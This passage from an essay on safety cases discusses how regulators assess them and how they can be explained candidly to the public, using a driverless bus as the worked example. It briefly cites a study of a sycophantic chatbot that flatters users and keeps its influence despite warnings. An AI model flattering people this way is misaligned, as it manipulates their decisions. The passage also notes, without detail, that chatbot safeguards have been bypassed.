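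Giving assessors an argument against each safety case would address Leveson's worry that a regulator comes to think like the developer. To test whether this works, a regulator could plant serious flaws in several old safety cases, mix them with sound ones, and give them all to its assessors, with a random half also receiving the arguments against. If that half found more of the flaws without rejecting more of the sound cases, the regulator would have good reason to adopt the practice. The regulator would also learn how many flaws its assessors miss now, which the public has at least as much reason to know as the developer's own estimate of risk.

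The regulator also needs a list of the assumptions the conclusion depends on, with the evidence for each. In the seven-day shutdown example, the list would include the assumption that nobody waits for approval between detecting an attack and starting to respond. The regulator can check such an assumption with an unannounced drill. It should judge the most doubtful assumptions one at a time, because an overall score can hide a single failure serious enough to make the system dangerous.

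Finally, the developer should commit in advance to a list of observations that would make it withdraw the claim. For the shutdown claim, these might include an attack that went undetected for more than a day, or a drill in which staff took three days to switch the model off. The regulator could then compare each incident report with the list. A company under commercial pressure may still find reasons to keep its model running, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that an independent authority could oversee the decision to shut it down.

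## Explaining a safety case to the public

A regulator can spend months on a safety case, but few other people will read more than a page or two. The full documents keep growing. According to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), the report for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in June 2024 had 6 pages of assessment, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had more than 200. Somebody has to choose what lay readers learn from these documents, and that choice affects whether their trust is warranted.

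### A safety case and a "trust case" for buses

The clearest attempts so far concern self-driving vehicles. The British standard PAS 1881:2022 requires organisations that trial them to publish an accessible version of their safety case. CAVForth, a British driverless bus project, promised on its website that "independent experts in the field" would audit its safety case before the buses entered public service. Readers can't judge much from that promise without knowing who the experts are and who pays them.

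The Norwegian TrustMe project, which began in 2020, wrote two documents for the public about self-driving buses. The first was a "safety case for the public". Its aims, according to *Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), were to let people know that safety evidence exists, tell passengers what matters for their safety, and describe the vehicle's limitations openly. These buses have plenty of limitations. For example, Myklebust, Stålhane and Wu (2022) report in *Agile safety case for vehicle trial operations* that many of these shuttles can't steer around an obstacle in their path, which matters to cyclists.

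The second document was a "trust case", which covers what passengers care about, whether or not it belongs in a safety case. The topics in *Trust Case and the Link to Safety Case* (Stålhane and Myklebust, 2021) include punctuality, wheelchair access, smooth rides, help after an accident and protection from robbery. Most came from two focus groups that a bus company in Trondheim arranged.

The project wrote a trust case because it had concluded that trust and safety are not correlated. The 2021 paper says, more cautiously, that assessments of the two are "not necessarily correlated". Two years later, *Autonomous Vehicles* reported that literature studies, focus groups and surveys had found they "are not correlated".

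There is little published evidence for this. To measure a correlation, the researchers would have needed to compare how much people trusted several buses that differed in safety. The 2021 paper mentions a survey of 311 passengers and interviews with 18, but reports no such comparison. In another survey, Stålhane and Myklebust asked 55 people to define "trust" and "safety". The most common answer for trust was feeling comfortable, and the most common one for safety was an objective evaluation. This shows that people use the words differently, but two things can be defined differently and still be correlated, as height and weight are.

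The focus groups suggest that passengers want to know things a safety case leaves out, which is a weaker claim than that trust and safety are uncorrelated. If they were uncorrelated, passengers would trust dangerous buses as much as safe ones, and a trust case would not help, because a dangerous bus can also be punctual and comfortable. Stålhane and Myklebust hope that a safety case and a trust case together will help manufacturers and operators gain public trust, but a passenger who feels safer because the seats are comfortable has been misled, even if everything she read was true.

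### Which words reassure people

Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) describes research for the British government on how to talk to the public about checks on AI. Thirty-five people each took part in two focus groups, a week apart, and discussed terms such as "audit" in connection with driverless cars, health care, lesson planning and phones that recognise their owner's face.

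The term "formal verification" did little to reassure participants, who heard it as jargon. One remarked, "They're saying something but it means nothing". "Safety testing", "legally compliant" and "validation" reassured them much more. "Validation" did so partly because its accompanying explanation mentioned an independent check.

These reactions are weak evidence of how good the checks are. A company that replaced "formally verified" with "validated" on its website might reassure more people without checking anything more carefully.

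Participants cared at least as much about who does the checking as about how it is done. They wanted an independent body with the right expertise, and did not trust developers to assess their own products. Most only needed to know that a product was certified. Thinks Insight & Strategy therefore advises promoting "the 'who' rather than the 'what'" and offering shortcuts instead of detail.

That advice fits the finding that certification seals raise trust among people who trust the issuer, but a seal doesn't let readers check whether the issuer deserves that trust. Discussions among 35 people also can't show how common a view is. A public summary should therefore start by naming the checker, then explain what the checker did.

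Some participants wanted to wait until many other people had used driverless cars safely, even if the cars were certified. Waiting is sensible for one cautious person, because a long record is better evidence than a certificate, but it can't work for a whole town, because some people have to use the cars to create that record.

### Short documents tested on readers

No AI developer appears to have published a test of whether a plain-language safety report helps lay readers tell safe systems from dangerous ones. The closest study is *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), led by researchers at Nokia Bell Labs. It compared a full report on an AI system's risks and benefits with a short illustrated card on the same topics. The 235 participants included 105 members of the public. Each participant read a card about one imaginary supermarket system and a report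 about another, and after each one wrote an email supporting or opposing that system.

Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which document the writer had used. Members of the public averaged 2.92 out of five with the card and 1.91 with the report, and finished about a minute sooner with the card. Seventy per cent preferred the card.

This is good evidence that a short document helps people use information. But emails earned high grades for specific and varied arguments, and there was no right answer about whether to support the system. Bogucka and colleagues did not test whether a card about a badly tested system would lead more people to oppose it.

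Short formats can also be misunderstood. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* describes interviews with 16 people about a label modelled on the European energy label. They liked its simplicity, but some misunderstood the overall score and the word "robustness". Half doubted that the label's issuer would be objective.

Barrett and colleagues want a safety case to show that its simplifications are true enough for the decision at hand. This standard is also useful for deciding what to leave out of a public explanation. For someone deciding whether to take the bus, the explanation could round 398,700 kilometres of trials to 400,000, but it should mention that nobody has tested the bus on ice, because she might decide differently in January.

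### Rewriting "mathematically verified safe"

Suppose that the town advertises its driverless bus as "mathematically verified safe". Engineers have in fact proved that the driving program never chooses a speed at which the bus could not stop within the range of its sensors. A resident who knows only the slogan could easily infer that:

- the bus can't hit anyone
- the proof covers the sensors and brakes as well as the program
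- the bus is as safe on ice as on a dry road
- somebody independent checked the proof
- the proof will still apply after the next software update
- the bus is safer than the one it replaces

None of this follows from what the engineers proved. The town could publish the following summary instead, in which all the details are invented.

> The driverless bus on Route 5 travels at up to 30 km/h and does not run in snow or ice. We believe it is at least as safe as the bus it replaces. Engineers have proved that the driving program never sets a speed at which the bus could not stop within the range of its sensors. The proof assumes that the brakes work as well as they did in tests and that the sensors detect everyone in range. The bus may not be able to stop for someone who steps out right in front of it. In trials on this route, the buses drove 400,000 km and had 2 collisions, in which nobody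 was hurt. Buses with drivers have about 4 collisions over that distance, but the difference could be luck. The trials were too short to show how often the bus will injure someone. In 200 tests at dusk, it detected a person in dark clothes too late 3 times. Example Inspections, which the manufacturer chose and paid, checked the proof and the trial records. We will stop the service if the bus seriously injures anyone, if it has more than 3 collisions in any 100,000 km, or if the driving program changes and nobody has checked the proof again. We ask people to cross in front of this bus only where they would cross in front of any other.

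The dusk tests show that one of the proof's main assumptions sometimes fails, which readers could not have learned from the slogan. The warning about luck is also necessary, because if the new bus were exactly as safe as the old one, it would still have had two collisions or fewer about 24% of the time. A bus that injured someone every 133,000 km on average would have had a one in 20 chance of completing the trials without injuring anyone.

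The evidence for including each part varies a great deal in strength.

| Part of the summary | Reason to include it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim and what it leaves out | Three of ten people who saw icons on a password manager's verified features thought the whole product was verified | Weak, because the sample was tiny |
| Risks as counts | People who read the odds were less willing to share data when the protection was weaker | Fairly strong, but only for imagined decisions |
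| How uncertain the figures are | Numerical ranges hardly reduced trust in the source, but readers had trouble telling wide ranges from narrow ones | Strong on trust in the source, weaker on the width of ranges |
| Main assumptions | Bluetooth pairing was insecure although a proof covered a slightly different version of it | A real failure, but no test on readers |
| Who checked, and who paid | Seals raised trust among people who trusted the issuer | Moderate on issuers, none on whether readers respond to who paid |
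| Known failures | People revised their trust in a model after seeing how well it performed | Strong for performance people see, untested for failures they read about |
| What would make the town stop | Reporters and regulators could hold the town to a published promise | No test on readers |

The advice about crossing the road is there because warnings often leave people unsure what to do. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave some of 500 American participants cards explaining the risks of using chatbots for health information. The others saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. The cards reduced trust but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Many who read them concluded they should verify important information, but few described what they would verify or how.

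A chatbot's developer would find such a summary harder to write. Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably quantify how often a question to a chatbot leads to harm, so a warning should focus on where harm is likely. For a claim that a chatbot doesn't help novices make weapons, the developer could report how many people took part in its trial and say that its figure for the yearly risk of disaster is a judgement. It could not describe every known failure, because explaining how somebody got past the safeguards would help others do the same, but it could publish the number of such failures and name the regulator that has seen the details.

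### Testing a summary before publishing it

A summary should make readers trust a strong case more than a weak one. To test this, a researcher can write a second version that describes a weaker case with the same tone and length. For the bus, the researcher might write that the engineers proved only that the doors stay shut while it moves, that the trials covered 4,000 km, and that the manufacturer checked its own work. Each reader gets one version at random.

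Suppose, using invented figures, that the strong case justifies 80% confidence that its bus is at least as safe as the old one, and the weak case justifies 40%. The researcher tests the candid summary and the slogan, which could be used for either bus because both have a proof of something.

| | Confidence in the bus with the strong case | Confidence in the bus with the weak case | Average confidence | Average error |
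|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified by the evidence | 80% | 40% | 60% | – |
| Readers who see nothing | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20 points |
| Readers of the slogan | 85% | 85% | 85% | 25 points |
| Readers of the candid summary | 75% | 45% | 60% | 5 points |

The slogan raises average confidence by 25 points but makes it less accurate. The candid summary doesn't change the average, but it cuts the error from 20 points to 5. A town that measured just average trust would conclude that only the slogan had worked.

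Researchers often report average trust ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), AI-written explanations of charts about AI models raised 128 people's average trust from 3.76 to 4.01 out of five, and their average sense of understanding from 3.61 to 3.96. Neither increase shows whether people became better at judging what to trust.

In practice, nobody knows that the right figures are 80% and 40%, but the researcher can still measure the gap in trust between the two groups of readers. That gap is zero for the slogan and 30 points for the candid summary. A summary fails if it raises trust equally for both cases, even if it raises trust a lot.

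She needs enough readers to detect a small gap. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study with about 100 readers per version would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points. For a gap of 5 points, she would need about 400 per version. She should decide in advance how large a gap the summary has to produce to count as a success, so that a company can't run a small study and claim success from any difference.

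She should also ask factual questions, such as whether the proof shows that the bus will notice every pedestrian. The robo-advisor experiment showed that people's own sense of understanding is a poor substitute. If readers answer the questions correctly but trust both buses equally, clearer wording is unlikely to help. They may think the difference doesn't matter, or they may be judging the bus on something else, such as drivers' jobs.

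Finally, she should observe what readers do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) had people discuss a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Explicit warnings about the flattery slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them. For the bus, the researcher could offer each reader a free ticket for either the driverless bus or an ordinary one. At least one version of the summary will be false, so she would have to tell everyone the truth before they travelled and let them choose again.

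### The cost of candour

A manufacturer might object that these admissions will frighten people away from a safe bus, and there is some evidence for this. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, average trust in chatbots was 3.13 out of five without the risk cards and 2.73 with them. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) found that detailed notes about the use of AI in news articles reduced readers' trust and willingness to subscribe, although one-line notes did not. That study had only 40 participants.

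Lower trust may be more accurate, however. In the chatbot experiment, among people who hadn't seen the cards, those who knew least about how chatbots work trusted them most. The cards narrowed the gap in trust between the least-informed people and better-informed ones. Prajod found that readers checked sources more often after either kind of note. But neither study compared good systems with bad ones, so trust may have fallen too far.

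A candid summary could do serious harm if the bus is safe, since some people will drive instead and have accidents. Suppose 1,000 residents would ride after reading the slogan, whether the bus was safe or dangerous. After reading a candid summary, 900 would ride a safe bus and 500 would ride a dangerous one. The candid summary therefore keeps 100 people off a safe bus or 500 off a dangerous one. If avoiding a safe bus and riding a dangerous one do equal harm per person, the candid summary is better overall when more than one bus in six is dangerous. If riding a dangerous bus does ten times as much harm, that threshold falls to about one in 50.

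The case for candour is therefore weakest where a strict regulator has removed nearly all the dangerous systems. It is much stronger for frontier AI, because officials in most places do not decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A manufacturer also can't ask for an exception by saying that its own bus is safe, because the manufacturer of a dangerous bus would say the same.

Authors can limit the loss of trust without hiding anything. Giving a numerical range damages trust less than saying vaguely that a figure could be higher or lower. Comparing the bus with the one it replaces also helps, because two collisions may sound alarming to someone who does not know that ordinary buses have four.

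### When research on trust becomes manipulation

Companies could use research on how wording affects trust to win trust that their systems don't deserve. For example, a company could read the results of the British focus groups and label all its products "validated", or reuse the poorly understood sample reports from the privacy experiments to collect more data.

Testing strong and weak versions of a safety case can distinguish honest uses of this research from manipulative ones. A developer that picks the wording with the highest average trust is trying to persuade, and would pick the same wording if its system were dangerous. A developer that picks the wording with the largest gap in trust between the strong and weak versions will lose trust if its own case is weak. Few companies will volunteer for that, so a regulator or independent body should choose the wording, or at least run the test.

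Even then, a developer could commission 20 tests and publish only the most flattering one. It should have to register each test beforehand and release every version it tried, along with the results. Residents could then see that the town had considered the phrase "mathematically verified safe" and why it had rejected it.

The subjects in TrustMe's trust case still pose a difficulty, because good news about punctuality or wheelchair space may make people think the bus is safer. Passengers have a right to this information, and a town that provides it is not manipulating anyone. The researcher can check for the effect by including the information in only half of the summaries and asking every reader how likely the bus is to hit someone. If readers who see it give lower estimates, the town should put it on a separate page.
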